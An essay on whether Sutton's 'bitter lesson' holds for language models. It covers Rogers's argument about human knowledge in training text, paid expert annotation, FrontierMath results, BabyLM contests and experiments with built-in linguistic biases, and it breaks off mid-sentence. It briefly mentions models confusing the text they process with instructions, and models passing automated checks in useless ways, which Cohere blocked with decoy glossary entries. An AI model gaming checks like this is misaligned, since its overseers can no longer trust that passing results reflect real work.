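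KubeDojo reports some figures from one of Jelinek's later slides that are more useful than the joke. The recogniser was 35 per cent accurate when it used phonetic spellings of words and expert estimates of probabilities. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent when the probabilities were learned from data instead, but it was only 43 per cent with learned probabilities and ordinary spelling. The conditions of the test are unclear, so the exact figures deserve caution, but they suggest that the experts knew which sounds make up a word even though they estimated probabilities badly. IBM kept this knowledge of sounds in its pronunciation dictionary. In the 2004 lecture "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", Jelinek tried to correct the impression the joke had left.

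### Two forerunners in language processing

Ten years before Sutton's essay, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made a similar case about data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), they argued that simple models with a great deal of data beat more elaborate models with less. They attributed the greater progress in speech recognition and translation than in other language tasks to the supply of examples. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, and this work produces the examples that a program needs. People don't routinely parse sentences, so parsers depended on much smaller, specially made collections. The article drew on experience with large datasets rather than a controlled experiment. Its argument also differs from Sutton's because cheap computation doesn't by itself make data plentiful.

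Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, tried the idea on tasks that did need specialists. They used one neural network design for four tasks: labelling parts of speech, marking short phrases, finding names, and labelling who did what to whom. Other systems used features that people had chosen for each task, such as word endings. Collobert and colleagues deliberately ignored much of this knowledge and let the network learn its own representations, mostly from unlabelled text. The tagging program they released performed well and needed little computing power.

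Their work showed that a team could remove a lot of linguistic knowledge from the design of a language system without ruining it. The task still depended on linguistics, because the four jobs were categories from linguistic analysis and somebody had to label examples of them.

### How far the historical argument reaches

Sutton chose four fields and did not count cases that contradict the pattern, so his essay can't show how often it holds. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) offers a counterexample from chess, one of the four fields. Leela, a large neural network, learned chess from its rules by playing an enormous number of games. The developers of Stockfish, an older chess program, used Leela's techniques to train a network hundreds of times smaller and combined it with their own efficient search. With this network, Stockfish beat Leela, and it now runs on a phone.

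This is a good argument against assuming that the larger model always wins, but a weaker one against Sutton. By Breunig's own account, Stockfish's human-made method of judging positions had held it back, and its makers replaced that method with a learned one. They kept search, one of Sutton's two general methods.

Sutton also doesn't say how long the long run is. If a parse improves a translation system today, a defender of his view can always reply that more computation will make the parse unnecessary later. That may be true, but it doesn't help a team whose product has to work next year. den Hengst (2019) made this point soon after the essay appeared, and added that practical, field-specific work had produced the datasets and funding that general methods later relied on.

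A different problem with Sutton's account of computer vision is that the networks he describes still rely on human design. He says that modern networks have discarded earlier ideas about edges and shapes and use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution slides the same small pattern detector across the whole image, so a network that has learned to spot an eye in one corner can spot it anywhere. In *A Better Lesson*, published within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had designed this ability into the networks. He thought it pedantic to make a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and expected that doing so would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

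Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, points to the Vision Transformer of 2020, which replaced convolution with attention between patches of the image and reached the best results of its time after training on more than 300 million images. Defenders of Sutton can fairly say that even the very sensible assumption built into convolution turned out to be dispensable, but doing without it required a very large collection of images.

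Some assumptions, however, are still needed. Yan's *Bias is the Absence of Data* describes a recent system for matching points between images that draws on large pretrained models. The system still needed to refine its answer in repeated steps, and its error nearly doubled when its makers used the same amount of computation for a single direct prediction. It no longer needed a component that compares all the points with each other, although that had seemed the more natural thing to build in.

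One commenter under Brooks's post, who thought both sides were right, suggested a better guide, which is to build in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Harpy's grammar failed this test because it did not cover every reasonable sentence a speaker might say. A pronunciation dictionary is safer if people can add to it. A mild preference for certain analyses of a sentence should do less harm than a fixed rule, because enough contrary data can override it. Experiments are needed to measure how much data such a preference saves.

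Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, based his April 2019 reply to Sutton on a basic trade-off in statistics. A model needs few human assumptions when it has enough data, but human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data is scarce. Some defenders of general methods now accept this limit. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* (2026) attributes the success of scaling in language to the almost unlimited text on the internet, and contrasts it with medical imaging, where good scans and expert annotations are scarce. Many languages also have very little text.

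Brooks also objected that general methods move human work instead of removing it. Somebody has to design the network, assemble the training set and encode in its labels what the system should learn, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. Sutton has since moved some way towards this view, saying in 2025 that language models are also a way of putting in human knowledge. Brooks also thought that computer chips were no longer improving fast enough for Sutton's premise to hold, and that the expense of training would make the approach unsustainable.

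The objection about cost has not held up as a forecast for language, since companies have gone on to train very large general models. But it does identify a change in the argument, because Sutton relied on computation getting cheaper, whereas much of the recent growth has come from spending more. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* (2026) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and says that progress would be slower without the investment. A small team could wait for faster chips, but it cannot expect its budget to grow in the same way, although it can rent a model that a larger company has trained.

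Breunig's other point, which bears more directly on language, is that success is easy to measure in all four of Sutton's fields. The rules of chess and Go determine who won, a transcript can be checked against the spoken words, and people can label most of what appears in a photograph. A Go program can also play itself millions of times and learn from every result.

Language meets this condition in pretraining, because the text itself contains the right answer to every next-word prediction. This probably helps explain why Sutton's argument has worked so well for language models. The condition is harder to meet when the task is writing a useful summary or choosing the right degree of politeness in Korean. A model can produce any number of summaries, but more computation improves them only if a person or another program can judge which are better.

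## The view that human knowledge has moved into the training data

A third view holds that language models depend on human knowledge to succeed, even though engineers put very little grammar into their design. Anna Rogers, a natural language processing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, presents this view as a reply to Sutton in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). She begins with two readings of his essay. The "soft" reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, since very large models still get facts wrong and can confuse the text they are processing with the instructions they should follow.

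Rogers objects that the soft reading leaves open whose knowledge it refers to. Sutton wrote about the knowledge of researchers who build a system. A team can follow his advice exactly, build in nothing about language, and still depend entirely on the people who wrote the training text.

Rogers thinks readers missed this because the essay begins with chess and Go. A program that learns by playing itself generates its own data, can concentrate on the positions it handles badly, and gets equally reliable information from every game. Developers of language models depend on text that people have already written, which may not be the text they want, and its quality depends on why it was written. Rogers concludes that scaling has increased the field's dependence on "handcrafted knowledge" and reduced researchers' control over it. The term "handcrafted" suits the parses that annotators added to sentences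 for machines to use, but it is a stretch for most of this text, such as online complaints about hotels, which people wrote for other purposes.

### Knowing a language and knowing about it

How much this argument helps linguists depends on what kind of knowledge the text contains. Fluent English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and would find "an old little lovely house" odd, but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. They can know the language without having the knowledge about it that lets a linguist state the rule.

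Training text supplies mostly the first kind, since it consists largely of sentences that people wrote in languages they knew. The web also contains grammar books, dictionaries and arguments about usage, so a model gets some explicit description, but only as a tiny part of the whole.

It is slightly misleading to say that the knowledge has moved from the design to the data. The hand-written rules and parses of earlier systems described language, while the training data that replaced them is mostly examples of people using it. Rogers's argument shows that engineers depend on speakers and writers, but not that they depend on linguists, so Sutton could still be right on that narrower point.

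### Choosing the data, and the rare patterns

Developers also choose which texts to train on. In a "data ablation", a team trains models on different selections of text, scores each model on benchmarks picked in advance, and keeps the selection with the best scores. Rogers sees this as a new form of what early AI programmers did when they wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now sample hundreds of examples for each pattern. The new practice requires less knowledge, because a programmer had to recognise a pattern before writing it, while a team running a data ablation needs only the scores. Any knowledge of language that guides the choice comes from the people who wrote the benchmarks.

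Rogers thinks this approach works well for common patterns and badly for rare ones because of how word frequencies are distributed. According to Zipf's law, a rough regularity of all large collections of text, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. In a language with a million different words, the share of the text taken up by the word at rank r would be about:

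1 ÷ (14.4 × r)

The thousand most common words would then make up about half of any text, so nearly any sample covers them. The millionth most common word would appear about once in 14 million words. Rogers says the patterns in this long tail are neither covered nor known, and expects them to remain out of reach forever.

For single words in a language with plenty of text, "forever" is too strong. In ten trillion words, the millionth most common word would still occur about 700,000 times if the law held exactly. The claim is more convincing for languages with much less text, and for combinations, such as an unusual construction in a text on an unusual subject, because the number of possible combinations is unlimited.

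Rogers's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that developers don't know which patterns are missing from their data, so they can only fix failures as they come across them. Knowing about a language might help here, since a thorough descriptive grammar lists patterns to look for, including some that a sample of ordinary text would be unlikely to contain. Rogers instead looks for a remedy in better incentives for the people who write and in methods for tracing what a model does back to the texts it learned from.

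### Sutton's position in 2025 and 2026

Sutton is closer to Rogers on language models than many people who cite him are. In a September 2025 interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the internet, but are also a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. If they do, language models would be another example of methods that rely on human knowledge losing to methods that scale better.

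Sutton uses "experience" to mean that a program acts, sees what happens and receives a reward that depends on the result. A language model learns what a person would write in a given situation. In his view, it never finds out whether that was the right thing to say, because nothing in its training defines the right thing. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton returned to his essay's argument that people who start from human knowledge get locked into it, though he admitted he was speculating about why this happens.

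Sutton's statements in 2026 keep to this position but vary in confidence. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), The Tech's report on his lecture at MIT, describes language models as both an example and a counterexample, and quotes him as saying "We just have to see" whether another approach will supersede them. He was firmer two months later at a conference in Shanghai, where, according to 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父*, he said that the method of transferring knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit, with many of the good sources used up. He has also founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience, so he now has a commercial interest in the prediction.

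The prediction has not yet been demonstrated at large scale. Sutton told the MIT audience that he could not show large examples because his proposed design needs networks that keep learning reliably without losing what they already know, and nobody has fully solved that problem. Trask replies in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that a system that did not imitate them would more or less have to rerun evolution.

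The main difficulty with language, more than cost, is that its conventions have to be learned from the people who use them. The German for "dog" is "Hund" only because German speakers use the word that way, and a program that had no contact with them or their writing couldn't discover this with any amount of computation. Sutton's side doesn't deny this. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that an agent's experience would include exposure to human culture. On language, then, Sutton and Rogers disagree less about whether the knowledge comes from people than about whether the system should get it from a prepared collection or through continual contact. Rogers worries about continual contact because if a company trained its customer service chatbot this way, its customers would suffer from the chatbot's mistakes.

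### What developers pay specialists to write

AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write the missing text, which describes what counts as doing a job well. A 凤凰网 feature on this work, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), attributes the demand to a difference between programming and most other jobs. A computer can test whether code runs, so a model can learn to program by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

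One of them, called Katya in the feature, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. She took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours.

Mercor, which sells specialised knowledge, mainly to companies that develop large models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91 per cent of the revenue came from those companies. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or about $410 million in six months. In November it raised $750 million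 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, though he has a commercial interest in that claim.

Individual pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, while the advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting from $45 an hour. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. If that held for the whole half-year, they earned a little over $500 a week each on average, so either the lawyers' rate is not typical or people work few hours.

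A lawyer only has to be good at the job to write an ideal answer, but writing the criteria requires saying what makes the answer good. Programmers once tried to get this kind of explicit knowledge from experts and turn it into rules. Rogers reports a similar observation by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the trial-and-error training now applied after pretraining takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did.

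But the knowledge is mostly about law, medicine or marketing. The contractors in 茄子's account are lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates. Of the tasks in these reports, Katya's second job was the closest to work on language itself. She rated a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, which took good English more than linguistics.

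The sums show what developers expect to gain from such work, but finding out how much it improved the models would require a comparison with models trained without it. Rogers would also ask about the contributors' incentives. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and its managers then cancelled it. She was afraid of losing the second as suddenly, so she worked on it until she had to sleep. Conditions like these are unlikely to produce the most careful judgements.

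### Text written by models

If models can write their own training text, developers may need fewer people. Cohere's translation system, which learned largely from translations produced by other models, shows that such synthetic data can work. Sutton nevertheless calls relying on it "a big mistake". Javed argues that this is because somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good, and for a new task, such as flying a drone by echolocation, that requires an expert in the field. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital suggested that a developer could see which dataset reduced the model's errors most. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if all the laboratories' engineers went on holiday.

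That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks synthetic data removes people altogether, but it leaves largely open what those people have to know. Data ablations already work roughly as Huang suggests, and they don't require the engineer to understand why one dataset is better.

Rogers objects more precisely that synthetic text can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. A model can write thousands more summaries, or pairs of questions and answers, to teach another model those formats, but it can't supply the facts or linguistic patterns in them, which have to keep coming from people. This seems right about where patterns originate, but a model can make a rare pattern common if somebody has thought to ask for it and the model already handles it correctly. For example, if an idiom occurs a hundred times in the pretraining text and the model has learned to use it, the model can write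 ten thousand new sentences containing it.

### FrontierMath and the open problems

Training on answers that a program can check poses a greater challenge to Rogers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. People supply the problems and the checker, but they don't have to show the model how to solve anything. Mathematics suits this method well, and Rogers takes an example from mathematics.

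The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them private. OpenAI paid for the collection's development and received access to much of it, which Epoch did not disclose at first. Rogers took this as a sign that even OpenAI thought the best strategy was to rely on task-specific human knowledge, whether it trained on the problems or only used them to choose other data.

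If access to the problems had been the main reason for OpenAI's scores, its models should have done much worse on problems OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on the two groups. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch had held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 42 per cent of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few problems the test could have missed a modest advantage, but the results do not support the idea that access explained the scores.

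Since then, models have solved nearly all of Tier 4. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier was released in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 90.2 per cent without the access that OpenAI had. The early and late scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June corrected twelve problems and removed seven, but changes of that size could not account for a rise from 5 per cent to over 90.

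Open problems are stronger evidence, since no benchmark contains their solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's own count of 63 per cent fully solved and another 27 per cent solved in special cases. For 42 per cent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A team cannot get results like these by collecting data that resemble the answers, because nobody had the answers.

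The models still draw on mathematics that people wrote. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that AI solutions range from reproducing something already in the literature to recombining known techniques in ways that can be legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom also tested five models on 68 open problems under fixed conditions, with a budget of $300 for each problem. Astra solved two and the others solved none, so success depends heavily on which problems a tester picks. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the ability comes from checkable training, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

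FrontierMath is therefore no longer a good example of success through task-specific data, but Rogers's conclusion about language still stands. Rogers holds that systems unavoidably depend on people where human knowledge is a large part of what has to be modeled, and explicitly contrasts such fields with abstract logic, so mathematics was an odd choice of supporting example.

### What carries over from mathematics to language

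Sutton had also treated mathematics as a special case. He told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning about the world, and in the 2026 podcast he pointed out that in Lean the effect of every step is known in advance. Lean can also check a proof unlike any a person has written. Whether a sentence is good Korean, by contrast, depends on what Korean speakers accept, which changes over time and which nobody has fully written down.

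Some parts of language work have checks like those in mathematics. A program can check whether a translation has kept every formatting tag, stayed under a length limit or used the customer's term for a product. Training on such checks should work for language as it does elsewhere, provided the model can't pass them in a useless way. Cohere had to add decoy entries to its glossary data to prevent this.

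For the rest, developers use substitutes, such as lists of criteria that people like Katya write and another model can apply to thousands of answers. The criteria make a vague task easier to check, but the result depends on the quality of the list. If the list leaves out politeness, for example, training does not reward the model for becoming more polite.

Another substitute, which needs no people, is a program that has a model translate an English sentence into French and back, then compares the result with the original. This catches a missing clause or a wrong number. But both "tu" and "vous" come back as "you", so the check would miss a bank letter that wrongly addresses the customer as "tu".

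## How much data a built-in assumption about language can save

In his reply to Sutton, Welling treated human knowledge and data as substitutes, so that a team short of one needs more of the other. Neither writer said how much data a given amount of knowledge replaces. A team that builds an assumption about language into a model would want to know how much text the assumption saves, and whether it still saves any when text is plentiful.

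### Why no learner works without a bias

A learner with no inductive bias could not learn anything from examples. Wolpert proved a version of this in 1996, one of several results known as "no free lunch" theorems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner gets an average of 50 per cent of unseen examples right across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes.

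Suppose a program is given a thousand sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical and has to label a new one. There are many ways to label all possible sentences that agree with those thousand labels. The new sentence is grammatical in half of them and ungrammatical in the rest, so any guess is right in half the cases. The program can do better only by treating some labellings as more likely than others, which means having a bias.

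People often cite the theorem to show that each field needs a learner designed for it. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorem gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings are noise. They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. The chance that a program can shorten a random string of bits by k bits or more is at most:

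2^(1 − k)

For a saving of 20 bits, that is about one in 500,000. Real datasets, by contrast, contain regularities and compress easily. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields without a special bias for any of them.

Neural networks seem to have such a preference. Goldblum and colleagues laid out tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as if they were images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still predicted well. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas, and its larger versions did so more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. That preference must come from their design, since they had seen no data.

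So the theorem does not show that a language model needs a bias specific to language. But such a bias could still save data, because the simplest pattern is not always the one that speakers follow. The Mixed Signals Generalization Set tests whether a model follows grammatical rules or superficial ones. In one task, a model is trained to accept "The big dog barked" and reject "A dog barked". Either the adjective or the word "the" could account for the difference, so the model is then tested on "A big dog barked", which has only the adjective. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always follows the superficial one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which one common type of model tended to follow the grammatical rules only after more than a billion words of pretraining. A generic learner can therefore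 acquire a bias towards grammar, but it may need a lot of text.

### Two ways the curves can run

Whether a built-in bias is worth having depends on the shape of two scaling curves. Suppose that a model's reducible error, the part that more data can remove, is:

A × D^(−a)

D is the amount of data. A sets how high the curve starts, and a sets how steeply it falls. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the formula.

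In the first case, the generic model has A = 10 and a = 0.30, and building in structure halves A without changing a. The generic model then needs about ten times as much data (2^(1 ÷ 0.30)) to halve its error and match the structured model. This factor is the same at every scale, so the built-in structure saves about nine thousand examples for a team that has a thousand and about nine trillion for a team that has a trillion.

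In the second case, the structure again halves A, but it also makes the curve shallower, with a = 0.25. This could happen if the built-in assumption is roughly right but makes finer distinctions harder to learn. The curves cross where 5 × D^(−0.25) = 10 × D^(−0.30), which gives D^0.05 = 2, so D = 2^20, or about a million.

| Amount of data | Generic model | Structured, same slope | Structured, shallower slope |
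|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.156 | 0.078 | 0.156 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 0.0195 | 0.0098 | 0.0276 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 0.0024 | 0.0012 | 0.0049 |

Hornstein's strong form of the specialists' view assumes something like the first case, since he expected structure to matter to engineers however much data they had. Sutton assumes the second. Rogers's view doesn't need either case, because it concerns what a unit of data contains, and better text would lower the error of both models.

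A study that stopped at a thousand units would find the structure helpful in both cases, so a result at one size is weak evidence of whether the advantage lasts. Real curves are also less tidy than these. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) compared twelve models of one general type, trained on between one million and one billion words. They tried to recover the links of a parse from each model's internal numbers, and recovered about 56 per cent for models trained on a million words, 69 per cent for a hundred million and 74 per cent for a billion.

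The models trained on less text did as well or better on three of six groups of grammar tests. One of the hundred-million-word models had a higher average score than all three billion-word models, and it scored 15 points higher than another model trained on the same amount of text with different settings. A gap that large between two single models could easily be mistaken for the effect of built-in structure.

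### Learning from as many words as a child

Since 2023, an annual contest called BabyLM has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Ten million words is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. Meta trained Llama 2 on trillions. More than half of the organisers' text is speech or scripted dialogue, and about 40 per cent is meant or suitable for children.

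The main grammar test is BLiMP, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" over "Even Bill would ever complain". The contest also tests paraphrase, inference and question answering after some fine-tuning.

In the first round, the winning model, trained on 100 million words, scored 0.74 overall, against 0.71 for Llama 2, which was trained on trillions. The two were nearly level on BLiMP, at 0.85 and 0.84, and Llama 2 did better on the fine-tuned tasks, even though it was not fine-tuned for them. The winner's largest lead was on the test of whether a model prefers grammatical rules to superficial ones, where it scored 0.47 against 0.26.

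Nobody had built that bias in as grammar. The winner, ELC-BERT, was a transformer with several general improvements, and its own innovation let each layer draw on a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. It also went through its text more than 450 times. Warstadt and colleagues, who organise the contest, point out that it processed about as many examples as BERT, a well-known earlier model, with a training set about 3 per cent as large. The team did save data, but achieved much of the saving by using more computation on the same text, as Sutton would recommend.

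Ideas taken from language and from how children learn it did less well. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried curriculum learning, which trains a model on easy material before hard material. They ranked sentences by length, word frequency or syntactic complexity, and most found no consistent improvement. One model trained on data ordered by difficulty did win a track, but its training also included new examples made by recombining text from different contexts. Two other teams used grammar more directly. One used a network that favours tree-shaped analyses, and the other started from word representations produced by a grammar-learning program. Neither finished in the top three of any track.

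The second round had a similar result. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), GPT-BERT won both text tracks by training a single network both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. It scored 86.1 per cent on BLiMP, against 69.2 for the best baseline, and was within 2.5 points of human performance. One team converted the text into phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language, to give the model something closer to speech. Models given written text divided in the standard way did better on the contest's tests, though the phoneme models were better at tasks about sound. A more promising idea came from the way adults talk to small children, often rephrasing the same sentence several times in a row. Adding artificial rephrasings improved some scores, but it remained unclear how the benefit depends on the number of rephrasings.

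Almost no model learned much about the world. On a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50 per cent, the best score was 58.4. The organisers suggest that the text may not contain the knowledge, or that current designs learn grammar more easily. If the first explanation is right, no assumption about grammar could supply the missing knowledge, because facts about the world don't follow from the structure of sentences.

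Entries that used more computation tended to score higher in 2024, so the organisers limited the next round to ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that changes to the design or the training objective won again, while curriculum learning was again the most popular approach. One winner in the smaller track chose which words to hide based on how hard they were for the model to predict. This is a kind of curriculum, but it is based on the model's own errors instead of a linguist's idea of difficulty. In the 100-million-word track, no entry matched the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules as a baseline. The baseline averaged 43.5 over all the tests, and the best entry averaged 36.6.

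The 2025 round also let models learn by interacting with a larger teacher model, a little as children learn from conversation. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained on dialogue and then rewarded for good replies. The best scored 56.4 per cent on BLiMP, where chance is 50 and the baseline reached 72.2. The models beat the baseline only at tracking which objects were in which box. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, note that no model in the interaction track outperformed those that only read text, and they have since merged the tracks.

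The 2026 round added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on the public leaderboard in May, while the contest was still open, were 80.8 per cent for English, 81.7 for Dutch and 78.6 for Chinese, each on its own test. A separate contest for Chinese attracted 18 teams. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that its top two systems both read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting it from left to right, which is again a general design choice.

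Wilcox and other organisers (2025) conclude from the first round that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, although not yet in a way that resembles human learning. The commenter had asked whether a machine could learn the basic properties of language from as little text as a child gets. For English grammar, the answer is almost yes, and linguists didn't have to design the machine.

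The contest is weaker evidence that built-in linguistic structure is useless, because few teams tried to build any in and the entries differ in many other respects. A model based on a good idea could score lower because its team had less time to tune it. Controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time, are better evidence of how much an assumption helps.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They kept the model's design unchanged and trained the model first on an artificial language made of brackets, a step they call pre-pretraining, and then on English.

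Brackets resemble grammar because an opening bracket creates an expectation that something later has to satisfy. In "the dog that the cats chase barks", the word "dog" creates an expectation of a singular verb, and the model has to hold on to it while it deals with the cats. Hu and colleagues compared four artificial languages:

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | Every bracket closes |
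| Many types, nested | ([{}]) | The last to open is the first to close |
| Many types, crossing | ([{])} | Every bracket closes, but pairs may cross |
| Copying | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

They expected the third language to work best, for two reasons. Dependencies in human languages mostly nest, but in a few constructions, for instance in Swiss German, they cross. Theoretical work also suggests that transformers can learn this language in a way that carries over to longer strings, but that they have more trouble with nested brackets of many types.

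The first experiments used a model with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and about 665 million tokens of English. About 30 million tokens of crossing brackets gave the best result of the four. Training longer on brackets reduced the benefit. Training on the copying language did not reduce the model's error on English, no matter how long the training lasted.

The controls are the most convincing part of the study. Training first on random strings made the model worse than no preparation, so the benefit does not come from a warm-up on just any data. Extra English of the same length helped less than the brackets, as did imitation bracket text that had the same short-range statistics but did not follow the bracket rule. Hu and colleagues then identified the half of the model's attention components that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, that half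 worked much better by itself than a random half, which suggests that the model had reused what it learned from the brackets.

A billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain level of error. A model of the same size trained first on brackets reached that level after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, or 33 per cent fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

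This saving is real but far smaller than the factor of ten in the worked example, since the ordinary model needed only about one and a half times as much data. The experiment also does not show how the saving grows with the amount of training data. If it stays at a third, a developer who trains on two trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, would save hundreds of billions. If the brackets save a fixed amount of about half a billion tokens, that developer would save less than 0.03 per cent. Hu and colleagues used each text only once in training, so they did not test the method on a small collection that has to be reused many times, where a saving would matter most.

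The knowledge here is very general and is built into the training data, even though the data contain no words. Somebody had to know that sentences contain dependencies that nest and sometimes cross, but nobody needed to know the grammar of English. Linguists also developed the classification of languages that guided the choice. Nested structure is common in computer code and arithmetic too, so it isn't clear that the bias is specific to language. The bias also lowered accuracy on a few of the BLiMP tests.

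### Distilling a preference into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, had a program generate thousands of artificial languages, whereas Hu and colleagues chose theirs by hand. They wanted to combine the strengths of neural networks and Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every hypothesis before any data arrive, and revises those probabilities with each example. With a good prior, it can learn from very few examples, but it is usually too restrictive to handle ordinary text.

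McCoy and Griffiths use a prior that favours artificial languages with short definitions. They draw a language from this prior, train a copy of a recurrent network on a few strings of that language, and test the copy on new strings. They then adjust the original network's starting values so that the next copy will learn faster. After up to 25,000 rounds, the network can quickly learn a new language of the same kind. They report that it learned formal patterns from a few examples, as a Bayesian model does. When they trained it on English, it outperformed a standard network on recursion (putting a phrase inside another of the same kind) and on priming (the effect of one sentence on how easily a reader processes the next).

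*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network has acquired a prior. A prior keeps influencing a learner throughout training, whereas these starting values only determine where training begins. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for just 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks for longer, it increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

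They also tested whether the network had learned the rule of a simple language in which a number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. The original evaluation used only the 25 most frequent strings, many of which also occur in training. Well and colleagues tried strings with up to 1,000 of each letter. After training on ten strings, the longest with four of each letter, the network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 51 of each. After training on 100,000 strings, with up to 37 of each, it was correct only up to 45. The Bayesian model that McCoy and Griffiths took as their standard learns the rule exactly and never fails. In a second language, which adds c's, more examples did help the network, raising its limit from 21 to 82.

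For an engineer, the failure to improve with more data matters more than whether the starting values count as a prior, because that failure looks like the second case in the worked example, where a head start brings a shallower curve. But one network and two tiny languages are weak evidence for that, and the English results do not show how much text the method saves or whether it would help a large transformer.

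### Models that build a parse as they go

The most direct way to give a language model grammar is to make it write parses. A syntactic language model produces the words of a sentence and its analysis together, as a single string. For "Cats chase mice", it might produce:

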